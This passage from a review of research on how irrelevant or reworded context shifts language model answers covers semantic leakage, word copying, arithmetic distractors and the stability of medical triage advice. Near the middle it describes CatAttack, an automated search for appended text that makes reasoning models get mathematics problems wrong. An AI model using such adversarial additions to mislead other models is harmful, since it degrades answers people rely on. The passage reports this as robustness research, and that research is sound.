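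One possible reason is that later training often makes a model more confident, so its probabilities move further when its preferred answer changes. Some of the increase would then come from larger shifts on the same questions, not from more changed answers. The comparisons also don't isolate which part of each training stage caused the increase.

### Does stability come with better performance?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues argued in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (February 2026) that instability largely goes away as models master a task. They reasoned that a question that is easy for a model should stay easy however it is presented. They concluded that researchers might need to put less effort into measuring and improving robustness separately.

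They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. Each question appeared in 24 versions, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three noise conditions (no noise, replaced spaces, or random 70-character strings at both ends). A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

Across the 54 pairs of model and benchmark, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. The models were 95% to 97% accurate on film reviews and robust on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Robustness would be much lower if errors on each version were independent, because a model with a 97% chance of being right on each one would get all 24 right only about 48% of the time.

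The results of Faghih and colleagues support the same conclusion. GPT-4.1's results differed after rewording on 14% of the factual questions, where it was 38% accurate, but on only 3% of school mathematics problems, where it was 94% accurate. Larger models and models using reasoning were also more consistent, though none was fully so.

Much of the apparent conflict with the nonsense experiment arises because the two studies measured different things. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mostly compared easy tasks with hard ones, since average accuracy on their benchmarks ranged from 45% to 97%. They found low robustness on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the same benchmarks on which Zhang and colleagues found instability. They also counted any difference among the 24 answers, including differences caused by random sampling. A model tends to be less certain on hard questions, so sampling alone would make it look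 less robust there. Zhang and colleagues removed the effect of sampling and measured only the change that the added text caused.

Disagreement remains over whether measuring accuracy can replace a test of stability. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same average accuracy, 81% and 80%, but their worst-tenth losses on MMLU-Pro were 26 and 10 points. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues themselves found a similar contrast between two sizes of gpt-oss. The two models were within a point of each other in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger one was robust on 78% of them and the smaller one on 56%.

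A model can also be stable because it is consistently wrong. As further support, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite a separate benchmark of questions about financial tables, on which Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness score.

Romanou and colleagues, who tested newer commercial models, also argue that one can't judge a model's robustness from its average performance. For each kind of change to the text, they took the largest loss of accuracy. These losses averaged 5.1 points for GPT-5, despite its high accuracy on the unchanged questions, compared with 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.6 for the open model Qwen3 32B. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They also ran each test only once, so some of the differences could be noise.

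The same problem appears when models act as agents, using software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that agents with identical scores under normal conditions could lose very different amounts of performance after a single disturbance. Each benchmark contributed only 25 tasks, so identical scores may hide some difference in ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise recommends testing reliability separately from capability. In other agent tests, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that rewording a prompt produced more variation than rerunning it unchanged.

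High accuracy on a task is therefore good evidence that a model will be fairly stable on it, but weak evidence that it will be as stable as another model with the same score. Even on the film reviews, where accuracy was at least 95%, 6% to 19% of the reviews got more than one answer across the 24 versions.

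## Unrelated words that carry meaning

Unlike nonsense, ordinary words can suggest a particular answer. For example, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver", and gave "eucalyptus leaves" as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. The meaning of a word in the prompt influences a part of the output that has no logical connection with it.

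### Measuring semantic leakage

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts about colours, animals, jobs, songs and other topics. They paired each with a control prompt that left out the irrelevant concept. For example, the control for a prompt that mentioned koalas was "His favorite food is". Thirteen models completed the prompts, usually ten times at each of four temperatures.

The researchers then compared each pair of answers with the concept. A pair scored 1 if the answer to the full prompt was closer in meaning to "koalas" than the control answer was, 0 if it was less close, and 0.5 if the two tied. The leak rate is the average score, which would be 50% if the concept had no influence.

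| Model | General training only | Trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 74.3% |
| GPT-4 | – | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | 76.9% |

*Leak rates from Gonen and colleagues, using an automatic similarity measure called BERTScore.*

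Two other automatic measures gave rates of 61% to 72% and 73% to 86%. Two people who didn't know the experiment's purpose compared the answers from the larger Llama 3 model, and their judgements gave a rate of 67%.

If the concept influenced half of the answers and the other half split evenly by chance, the leak rate would be 75%, so the rate isn't the share of answers that the concept influenced. The prompts were designed to provoke leakage, so these rates don't measure how common it is in ordinary text.

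Training a model to follow instructions increased leakage in all five Llama pairs, though the difference for Llama 2 13B was too small to be reliable. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards answers that seem specific and informative, and "school bus driver" is more specific than "teacher".

The school-bus answer may be reasonable, since the prompt has no correct continuation and people usually mention a detail for a reason. This defence works less well for idioms. In one prompt, a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak and stayed at home the next day with an injury, and the model had to name the injured body part. GPT-4o chose her ankle. The literal meaning of "feet" seems to have influenced the answer, even though the idiom has nothing to do with feet.

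Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether models were building a profile of the person. They gave nine models, mostly small open ones, prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Every model still leaked more than chance, and four leaked more than they did when both sentences were about the same man. Building a profile of Michael can't explain this, since the prompt contains no information about him. But a model could still be treating the two sentences as one connected text, so the result doesn't fully answer the defence.

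Unrelated words can change the tone of a model's output as well as its topic. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found that irrelevant emotional wording changed the output's emotional tone, and that targeted instructions could reduce the effect.

### Copying words from the context

"Eucalyptus" does not appear in the koala prompt, so the model must have reached it by association. Models also favour words simply because they have already appeared. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They measured it as the change in a token's score when some text comes before the question:

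change = score with the added text − score without it

Researchers tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on factual questions after adding a related fact, an unrelated fact, a false statement or a single random word. In every case, the models gave higher scores to words that had appeared in the added text. For example, adding the word "Promotion" made it a more likely answer to a question about the colour of a mango. The probabilities of such words typically started between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the added text could make them 10 to 100 times higher. False statements had a larger effect than true ones, so meaning affects how strongly the models copy words, although copying doesn't require it.

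The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 of them. They used an automatic search to choose which heads to switch off. The search rewarded choices that put the correct answer's score far above the distracting word's, and penalised switching off many heads. For questions about capital cities, it found 36 heads.

The added text moved the distracting word, on average, from about 1,757th place to 38th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens when these heads were on, but only to about 1,290th when they were off. Switching the heads off lowered performance on spelling correction and translation by at most 3 points.

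These results come from questions that the search had not used, so they are good evidence that the heads produce much of the effect. The search found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each of 15 kinds of fact, so the heads don't form a general copying unit.

Copying also rarely changed the final answer here. The correct capital ranked first on average, with or without the distracting text. Entrainment can make a distracting word much more probable but still far less probable than the correct answer, so it is most likely to change a decision when the top answers already have similar probabilities.

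Some of the copied context even improved the model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but its top answers included "Spanish" when the prompt followed a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia.

### How copying changes with model size

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models, which range from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the results with a power law:

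E(N) = a × N^b

E is the increase in the distracting word's score, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. If b is positive, the effect grows with model size.

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Distracting word | Smallest model | Largest model | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 |
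| "The water is warm." | warm | – | – | +0.091 |
| "Calculator." | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 |

*The sentences are examples of each type of context. The scores are averages over many questions in the experiment by Kukreja and colleagues.*

Under this law, a tenfold increase in model size more than halves the influence of a false statement but multiplies the influence of a random word by about 1.65. Pythia, the second model family tested, showed the same pattern.

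The first two rows are less relevant here, because a false claim about Germany's capital bears on the question. The words in the last two rows have no bearing on the question, and their effect grew with size.

That growth is less worrying than it sounds. An increase of 1.97 multiplies a word's odds against an unaffected rival by about seven, but "Calculator" starts with a tiny chance of being the answer. The correct answer's score also rose with model size, and its b of about 0.13 means it grew faster than the influence of an irrelevant sentence. These are also older models without instruction training, so the trend may not continue in current systems.

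Semantic leakage may also increase with model size. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) found that among Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, larger models tended to leak more, although the second-largest often leaked most.

### Another person's pronoun

Copying can influence what a model assumes about a person. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to fill gaps in sentences with a form of "he" or "she" (*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, first published in March). In one sentence, a mechanic tells a customer that ___ has completed the repair. The gap refers to the mechanic, and nothing indicates the mechanic's gender.

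The researchers then put another sentence in front, in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" car will be ready in the morning. "Her" refers to the customer, so it gives no information about the mechanic. They compared this with a version that used "his" and with unrelated introductory sentences without pronouns.

The customer's pronoun strongly affected the choice of pronoun for the mechanic. In most models, it predicted the choice better than the job, the grammar or the order of the options in the prompt did. All five models tended to repeat the gender they had just read, and feminine pronouns had the larger effect. Unrelated introductions changed the answers much less in most models.

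Without the extra sentence, four of the five models tended to follow cultural stereotypes about each role. That tendency mostly weakened or disappeared when the other pronoun was present. A bias test that uses isolated sentences could therefore misrepresent how the same model behaves in a longer document.

Kumar and colleagues argue that repetition can't explain everything. They tested statistically whether the answers could come from fixed tendencies that the other pronoun only shifts. In 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the answers didn't fit this explanation. However, the share depended heavily on the order of the options. For GPT-OSS 20B, it was more than a quarter with the masculine option first and only 3% with the feminine option first. The test doesn't identify what the models do instead.

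The models had to choose between two pronouns and had no good reason to prefer either, so even a weak cue could decide the choice. The researchers also had no results from people, who might show some of the same tendency.

Chen and colleagues found that mentioning a place can have a similar effect, even when there is no pronoun for the model to copy. They gave nine models sentences in which someone shopped at a cosmetics store, for example, or only walked past one, and asked for the person's likely gender. Across the female-associated concepts, mentioning one as part of the surroundings raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over male and female concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as when the person engaged with the concept directly.

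They also measured four models' next-word probabilities before asking about gender. On average, a concept in the surroundings roughly doubled the odds of the pronoun stereotypically associated with it. The comparison sentences were not a perfect match, since gender-neutral places also shifted the odds slightly towards "she", but averaging over male and female concepts cancels out that shift.

Most bias tests attach the stereotyped detail to the person being judged, so they would miss an effect that comes from someone else's pronoun or a shop the person walked past.

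### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic

Reasoning step by step might help a model set irrelevant details aside. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, using 100 school arithmetic problems. In one, the model has to work out Jessica's age, given how much older she is than Claire. The researchers added a sentence about the age of Claire's father, which doesn't affect the answer.

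When prompted to reason step by step, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95% of the original problems, but 72% when an irrelevant sentence was added. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63%) than when it was on another topic (81%).

With standard prompts and a single answer per problem, no method solved more than 18% of the problems with every added sentence. This measure is very strict because each problem had about 40 versions on average, and one wrong answer was enough to fail the whole problem.

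Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72% to 78%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88%. Codex is now old, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* found that newer reasoning models kept high accuracy on the same test even when they reasoned for longer.

Irrelevant text still impaired models on harder tests. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built arithmetic problems with precisely controlled distractors. The distractors affected both the steps that models chose and the arithmetic within those steps. Training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on kinds of problems not covered in training.

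### Cats and mathematics

The best-known recent example of distraction is a sentence about cats. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used an automated search, CatAttack, to find text that makes models answer mathematics problems wrongly. They first tried changes on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, then tested the successful ones on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

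A closer test on 225 problems used three additions: a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, and a question asking whether the answer could be around 175. R1's error rate was 1.5% without any addition. With the additions it was 4.5%, where a problem counted as wrong if any of the three led to an error.

This tripling is weak evidence of distraction, because three attempts give a model more chances to fail than one. If R1 had an error rate of 1.5% per attempt and its errors were independent, it would fail at least once on 4.4% of problems even if the additions had no effect. Errors probably cluster on hard problems, which would make that figure lower than 4.4%, but comparing three attempts with one still exaggerates the effect.

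The result for the sentence about cats is weaker still. According to the abstract, the sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the paper's results it left R1's error rate unchanged and raised that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by about a quarter. A misleading hint, rather than unrelated trivia, had the largest effect on R1: suggesting 175 as the answer doubled its errors.

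The additions also made some answers longer. More than a quarter of the responses from R1 and OpenAI's o1 grew to over 1.5 times their original length, although some would have done so anyway because length varies between runs.

### When longer reasoning hurts

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* used questions that require little reasoning. A typical one says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. In the transcripts, models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them, which may explain why Claude Opus 4 did worse as its reasoning grew longer.

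When questions contained five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers told the model how much to reason, so the long answers may have resulted from confusion more than they caused it.

OpenAI's o3 was an exception. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy improved as the researchers increased its reasoning, although it started from a lower level. However, it mistook trivial questions for famous puzzles. One question described the birthday paradox, a well-known probability problem, but asked only how many rooms there were. More distractions made o3 more accurate on such questions, probably by making the puzzle harder to recognise.

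In another task from the same paper, which is closer to judging people, models predicted the grades of 500 students from their habits. Study hours were the best guide, with a correlation of 0.73 with real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Showing it 8 or 16 other students with their real grades largely corrected this. Some models did not have this problem, and Qwen3-32B's predictions improved with more reasoning.

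*Lost in the Noise*, from January 2026, found that models were less accurate and wrote more reasoning when the added text was more similar to the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over 11 tests was 77.8 without added text, 70.8 with a random document and 48.0 with a passage written to resemble useful information.

The researchers also examined attention in one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using the counting questions with misleading numbers. The model attended much more to the distracting text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This correlation fits the idea that attention to distractors causes errors, but confusion could also cause the model to attend to distractors. Niu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause because they switched attention heads off and measured the result, though they tested only short factual completions.

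Distraction can affect evaluation too, since language models used as graders sometimes give credit to answers that have no content.

### One mechanism or several

Copying, association and distraction can occur together. GPT-4o gave "ant-covered chocolate" as the favourite food of someone who likes ants, which both repeats a word and builds on its meaning. In all three, a word only has to be present to have an effect. Niu and colleagues' random words had no connection to the question, and Chen and colleagues' koalas belonged to a different man.

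The evidence still favours several mechanisms. Copying can't produce "eucalyptus" from "koalas", and it doesn't fully explain why strings of invented words change exam answers that contain none of those words. Association can also continue when copying stops. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told to avoid a concept rarely mentioned it, but their output stayed closer to it in meaning than output from prompts that didn't include the concept.

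The opposite trends with model size also suggest this, though separate kinds of copying aren't needed to explain them. Kukreja and colleagues propose that larger models copy more strongly but also get better at filtering out meaningful text that conflicts with their stored facts. Such filtering would help little with the koala prompt, because no stored fact settles what Michael likes to eat. This may be why leakage doesn't seem to shrink as models grow.

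Errors in arithmetic seem to involve more than copying or association. A model that uses an irrelevant number in a calculation has treated it as part of the problem, and its answer may be a number that appears nowhere in the prompt. Copying or association could still start the error by drawing the model towards the irrelevant sentence.

A direct test would be to switch off the heads responsible for copying and see whether semantic leakage and reasoning errors also decrease, but none of these studies did that. Niu and colleagues found that the heads differ even between two kinds of factual question, so a single shared set of heads is unlikely.

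## Medical triage and record screening

Patients' messages contain many of the irrelevant features that researchers add in other tests, such as typing errors, stray spaces and exclamation marks. By 2025, hospitals were trying out language models to answer such messages, write clinical notes and help with diagnosis.

### Nine changes to patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect medical advice. They started with 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They had already removed cases in which gender matters medically.

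One of the changes swapped the patient's gender, and another removed all signs of it. Two more rewrote the message, one in uncertain language and the other in "colourful", more dramatic language. The other five added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the whole text in lower case or capitals.

Four models replied to each message three times: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model specialised in medicine. The smaller Llama model then read each reply and answered three yes-or-no questions about it:

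- Does it advise the patient to manage the problem at home?
- Does it advise the patient to come in to a clinic or emergency department?
- Does it recommend a further resource, such as a test, scan or referral?

To estimate the noise floor, the researchers also sampled extra replies to the original messages, and they subtracted it from the results.

| Increase after altering the message | Self-manage | Come in | Further resources |
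|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed | 7.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Answers that changed to less care | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Changes to less care that were wrong | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

*Percentage points above the noise floor, averaged over the nine changes and four models in The Medium is the Message. The last row covers only cases with an answer from clinicians.*

The paper's summary reports a 7% to 9% rise for self-management. This counts answers that changed in either direction, not only those that changed to advice to stay at home. Switches to self-management rose by about 5 points, and wrong switches by about 4. Colourful language changed the most self-management answers (12.9 points above the noise floor) and capital letters the fewest (5.4).

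### Why the direction of an error matters

One triage model can be far more dangerous than another with the same error rate. Suppose two models each give wrong advice to 40 of 1,000 patients. The first sends all 40 to unnecessary appointments, which wastes time, but a clinician sees them and can correct the mistake. The second tells 40 people who need care to stay at home, and nobody may notice until they get worse.

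Overall accuracy can hide such a difference. Gourabathina and colleagues found that accuracy on the patients' messages stayed about the same after the changes, even though wrong reductions in care became more common.

These reductions don't prove that typing errors or dramatic words push models towards less care. Models in tests like this recommend care for almost everyone, so even random changes in their answers will mostly lead to less care. In a later experiment with the same three questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B recommended self-management for only 10% of patients. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as general brittleness and don't argue that any particular change to the text reliably has a particular effect.

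The cause of the instability makes little difference to patients, because when a cautious model's recommendations change, they will mostly change to less care. But a developer who doesn't know the cause might filter out dramatic words and expect the problem to disappear.

After the researchers added extra spaces, errors increased by about 7 points more for female patients than for male patients. But the men and women had different complaints, so this comparison can't show that gender caused the difference.

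In a separate test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Altering the text lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points in conversations of several turns and by 7.5 points when the model simply read the case, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that conversations make the problem worse. The fall was also similar for most of the changes, from adding exclamation marks to removing the patient's gender, which again suggests general instability.

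### Drug use that the notes did not record

Models also read records to extract facts, and here an irrelevant word can put a false statement into a patient's file. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, used the part of hospital notes that covers habits and living conditions. Models had to classify each patient's drug use as current, past, or none or unknown. The researchers then calculated a false positive rate:

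false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

Llama 3.1 70B classified 66% of patients without recorded drug use as current or past users when the note recorded that the patient drank alcohol, and 29% when it didn't. The figures for smoking were similar, at 61% and 30%. When the note recorded both habits, the rate was 73%.

The task was to report what the note contained. Someone guessing about a stranger might reasonably treat drinking as weak evidence of drug use, but a later reader of the file can't tell whether a report of drug use came from the note or from such a guess.

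Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of alcohol to test whether they caused the errors. The false positive rate for drinkers fell from 66% to 55%, so the mentions were part of the cause. But the rate for the other patients also fell slightly, and the gap between the groups narrowed only from 37 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gap must therefore have another source, such as other details in the notes of people who drink.

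Changing the prompt helped more than deleting the words:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama3-Med42-70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 66% | – | – |
| Three examples | 48% | 67% | 63% |
| Up to eight examples | 46% | 63% | 37% |
| Warning against assumptions | 41% | 63% | 34% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 48% | 29% |

*False positive rates for patients who drank alcohol, from Sakib and colleagues. Llama3-Med42-70B is a medical model.*

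The step-by-step prompt also included worked examples, so for Llama the reasoning itself probably accounts for the drop from 48% to 34%. Even in the best result in the table, the model wrongly reported drug use for more than a quarter of these patients. The paper also doesn't report how much real drug use the models missed. A model that always answered "none" would have a false positive rate of zero, so some of the improvement may have come from models reporting drug use less often, even when it was real.

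The study gives no separate figure for negated statements. Its category "none or unknown" combines explicit denials with notes that never mention drugs, so the results can't show how often a model recorded drug use despite a denial. One sample note reads "Patient occasionally uses alcohol. Denies any illicit drug use." A model that recorded drug use here would have failed to apply "denies", perhaps because of the mention of alcohol.

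Llama made the error more often for men who drank (71%) than for women who drank (54%). Sakib and colleagues describe this as a pattern across models, but Qwen made the error more often for women (68%) than for men (61%). They also compared different patients rather than swapping the gender in the same note.

### Comparing models with medical students

A model's sensitivity to wording would be less worrying if clinicians were equally sensitive. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared models with clinicians in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, using 800 texts made from 200 cases. Half of the cases appeared in five versions: the original, one with the gender swapped, one with the gender removed, one in uncertain language and one in colourful language. The other half appeared in three formats: a written case, a conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and a summary of that conversation.

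Four models answered the same three questions about self-management, visits and resources. Three medical students, from a group of 36 whom the paper calls clinicians, also answered each question for each text. No student saw two versions of the same case.

The students recommended self-management much more often than the models, which almost never did so. The paper also concludes that changes of gender and style affected models more than people. This rests on mutual information, a measure of how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the altered ones:

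MI = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

Here *a* is the answer to the original, *b* is the answer to the altered version, and each can be yes or no. A higher score is supposed to mean more stable decisions.

The measure can give stable answers a low score when nearly all of them are the same. Suppose a student says yes to 50 of 100 original cases, then changes ten answers from yes to no and ten from no to yes. The student's score is 0.19, using natural logarithms. A model that says yes to 2 of the 100 cases and never changes an answer scores 0.10. The models' answers about self-management and resources were this lopsided, so their lower scores are weak evidence that they were less stable than the students.

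By contrast, changing the format shifted the students' recommendations but hardly changed the models' average. Students who read a summary of the AI conversation instead of the original case recommended self-management over 30% more and further resources 20% less.

The students may have been right to recommend less care if they saw less evidence of illness. The AI patient answered only the question it had just received, in a single sentence, so the summary left out any fact the AI doctor didn't ask about. The models may have looked stable only because they recommended care for nearly everyone. Gourabathina and colleagues mention lost information as one possible explanation, and another is that models are better than people at interpreting text written by models.

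### How much neutral rewording explains

Neither triage study compared its changes with a neutral rewording, so neither could separate the effect of a particular cue from the effect of editing the text at all. *Compared to What?* added this paraphrase control in 2026.

The study began with 919 diagnosis questions from medical exams in which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, while rewording one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference of about seven answers.

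To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers drew 10,000 new sets of 919 questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and compared the two flip rates in each. The gender swap flipped no more answers than the rewording did in 27% of the sets, which is above the usual 5% limit for calling a difference significant.

A 70-billion-parameter version did pass this test, with flip rates of 7.4% and 6.0%, so gender may sometimes have an effect of its own. The widely quoted figures of 14.9% and 14.1% show only that most flips after a gender swap would probably have followed any small edit.

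A fair comparison needs neutral rewording that changes about as much text as the edit being tested. On the self-management question, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when neutral rewording altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%. A rewrite in a dramatic tone would therefore seem to have a strong effect compared with a one-word paraphrase, even if the tone itself had none.

The researchers then retested 100 MedPerturb cases with matched rewordings. They used two Llama 3.1 models, four changes and three questions, for 24 combinations. For each combination, they compared the change with the rewording on five measures, for a total of 120 tests. Three measures used only the yes-or-no answers. The other two used the probabilities behind those answers, so they could detect shifts that leave the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%.

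If 12 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The researchers therefore divided the 5% limit by 12, a standard adjustment called the Bonferroni correction.

Only 5 of the 120 tests remained significant, all of them for colourful language and the smaller model. They covered two combinations, because several measures showed the same effect. On the self-management question, colourful language changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than the matched rewording did. No test of gender or of the larger model was significant.

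Of the 14 combinations that had exceeded sampling noise, 12 did not differ significantly from rewording. The 2025 studies therefore found real instability, but most of their claims about a particular cue remain unproven.

### Limits of the re-analysis

The control is much better for gender than for tone. Swapping the gender usually changed only a few tokens, and 98% of the rewordings for the two gender changes closely matched them in size. Rewriting a message in uncertain or colourful language typically changed more than half of its tokens, and most of the rewordings for these changes did not match them in size.

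A rewording this large may not be neutral either. In one example, a casual question about arm pain after sneezing became a long, formal message. The original asked only whether to worry, but the new version also asked whether the problem was urgent. The comparison was therefore between two changes of tone, one of which may also have changed the meaning. This makes a real effect of tone harder to detect.

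The tests used only 100 cases, so they could also miss modest effects, and they did not include GPT-4 or Palmyra-Med. A non-significant result here means that the researchers couldn't distinguish the cue's effect from the effect of rewording. It doesn't show that the cue has no effect.

The method can detect effects when they are large or consistent enough. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. The method also found a gender effect in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. For this test, the researchers estimated the direction of the effect:

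change in score = β × d + error

The score is the log-odds that the model assigns to "professor", and *d* is +1 when the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 when it turns a woman into a man. For Qwen3-32B, β was about −0.49. If the model considered "professor" and "nurse" equally likely for a man, that shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% for a woman with the same biography.

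The model was usually so certain that few answers flipped. The gender swap raised the flip rate by only 0.7 points more than rewording did, so the flip rate alone would have made this clear and consistent bias look negligible.

The researchers did not run this directional test on the triage questions, so they could have missed a small but consistent bias against women. They did run it for race, using 50 cases about pain treatment. Neither Qwen3 model was significantly more likely to refuse treatment to Black or Asian patients than to white patients.

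### Whether tone is irrelevant to a clinician

A double space has no medical meaning, but hesitant or dramatic wording may. A patient who "thinks" the pain is "sort of" in the chest may be unsure where it is, and a doctor would want to ask. Gourabathina and colleagues told a model to make messages colourful by adding words such as "really" and "very". Being very short of breath is a different symptom from being short of breath, so some of these edits may have changed the medical facts.

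But that can't explain all of the results. Stronger descriptions of symptoms should lead to more care, but in *The Medium is the Message*, colourful language produced the largest increase in switches to self-management, at 6.5 points.

A good reader may need to notice tone to correct for it. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a triage test in which an anxious patient exaggerates a condition and a dismissive one plays it down. The model has to infer the patient's style and use it to work out how urgent the case is. Tone helps the model interpret the message, but the correct urgency rating doesn't depend on it.

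The language of a message can also change a model's medical advice. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) described the same headache and vision problems to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model recommended the emergency department in 30% of its English replies and none of its Japanese replies. The paper attributes this to the model inferring the patient's country from the language and following that country's medical customs. This could be sensible for a patient in Tokyo but harmful for a Japanese speaker in Chicago. The test used only one set of symptoms, so the percentages may not apply to other conditions.

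Asking doctors about both versions of a message is a more direct way to check whether a change matters. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten qualified physicians and five models. The correct answer was defined as the majority answer of three physicians to the original message. GPT-4o agreed with it 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points.

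The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions:

| Change in accuracy | Self-manage | Come in | Further resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

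*Percentage points, averaged over two changes of gender and two of tone, from Sense and Sensitivity.*

The contrast with physicians is partly due to the selection of cases, because the researchers had chosen ones on which the physicians were stable. The models' losses still show that they often changed broad decisions, such as whether a patient should come in, when doctors saw no reason to.

This study had no paraphrase control either. For GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, tone had a larger effect than gender, but changing the tone also alters far more of the text, which could explain the difference.

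The direction of the errors also differed from the 2025 result. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altering the messages often made this worse. The studies used different models and different sources of correct answers, so a hospital would have to measure whether instability in its own model reduces or increases care for its patients.

### Results on current models

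All of these triage experiments used models that are now old. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (November 2026), Xia tested current models on 400 real cases from a hospital in Shanghai. Each case was written in six styles: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal and medically well informed. Checks ensured that the key facts stayed the same. Eight models diagnosed every version three times in Chinese and three times in English.

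| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3% | 94.0% |

*Range of diagnostic accuracy across the six styles in Chinese, from Xia.*

A study may find no difference only because it was too small. Xia therefore used equivalence testing, which requires a margin for differences too small to matter. Two conditions count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between them lies inside that margin. Xia set the accuracy margin at 3 points in either direction. The three strongest models met this standard for every style. For Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol, five of the intervals extended slightly beyond the margin, so the study can't rule out a somewhat larger effect on them.

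There is little sign that the stable averages hide changed judgements in individual cases. Xia compared Gemini's main diagnoses for the neutral and poorly educated versions of all 400 cases. The wording differed in 22 cases, but only in detail, such as adding that a heart condition affected a single vessel. Repeating an identical prompt produced about as much variation, with the main diagnosis staying the same in all three runs for 92% of cases.

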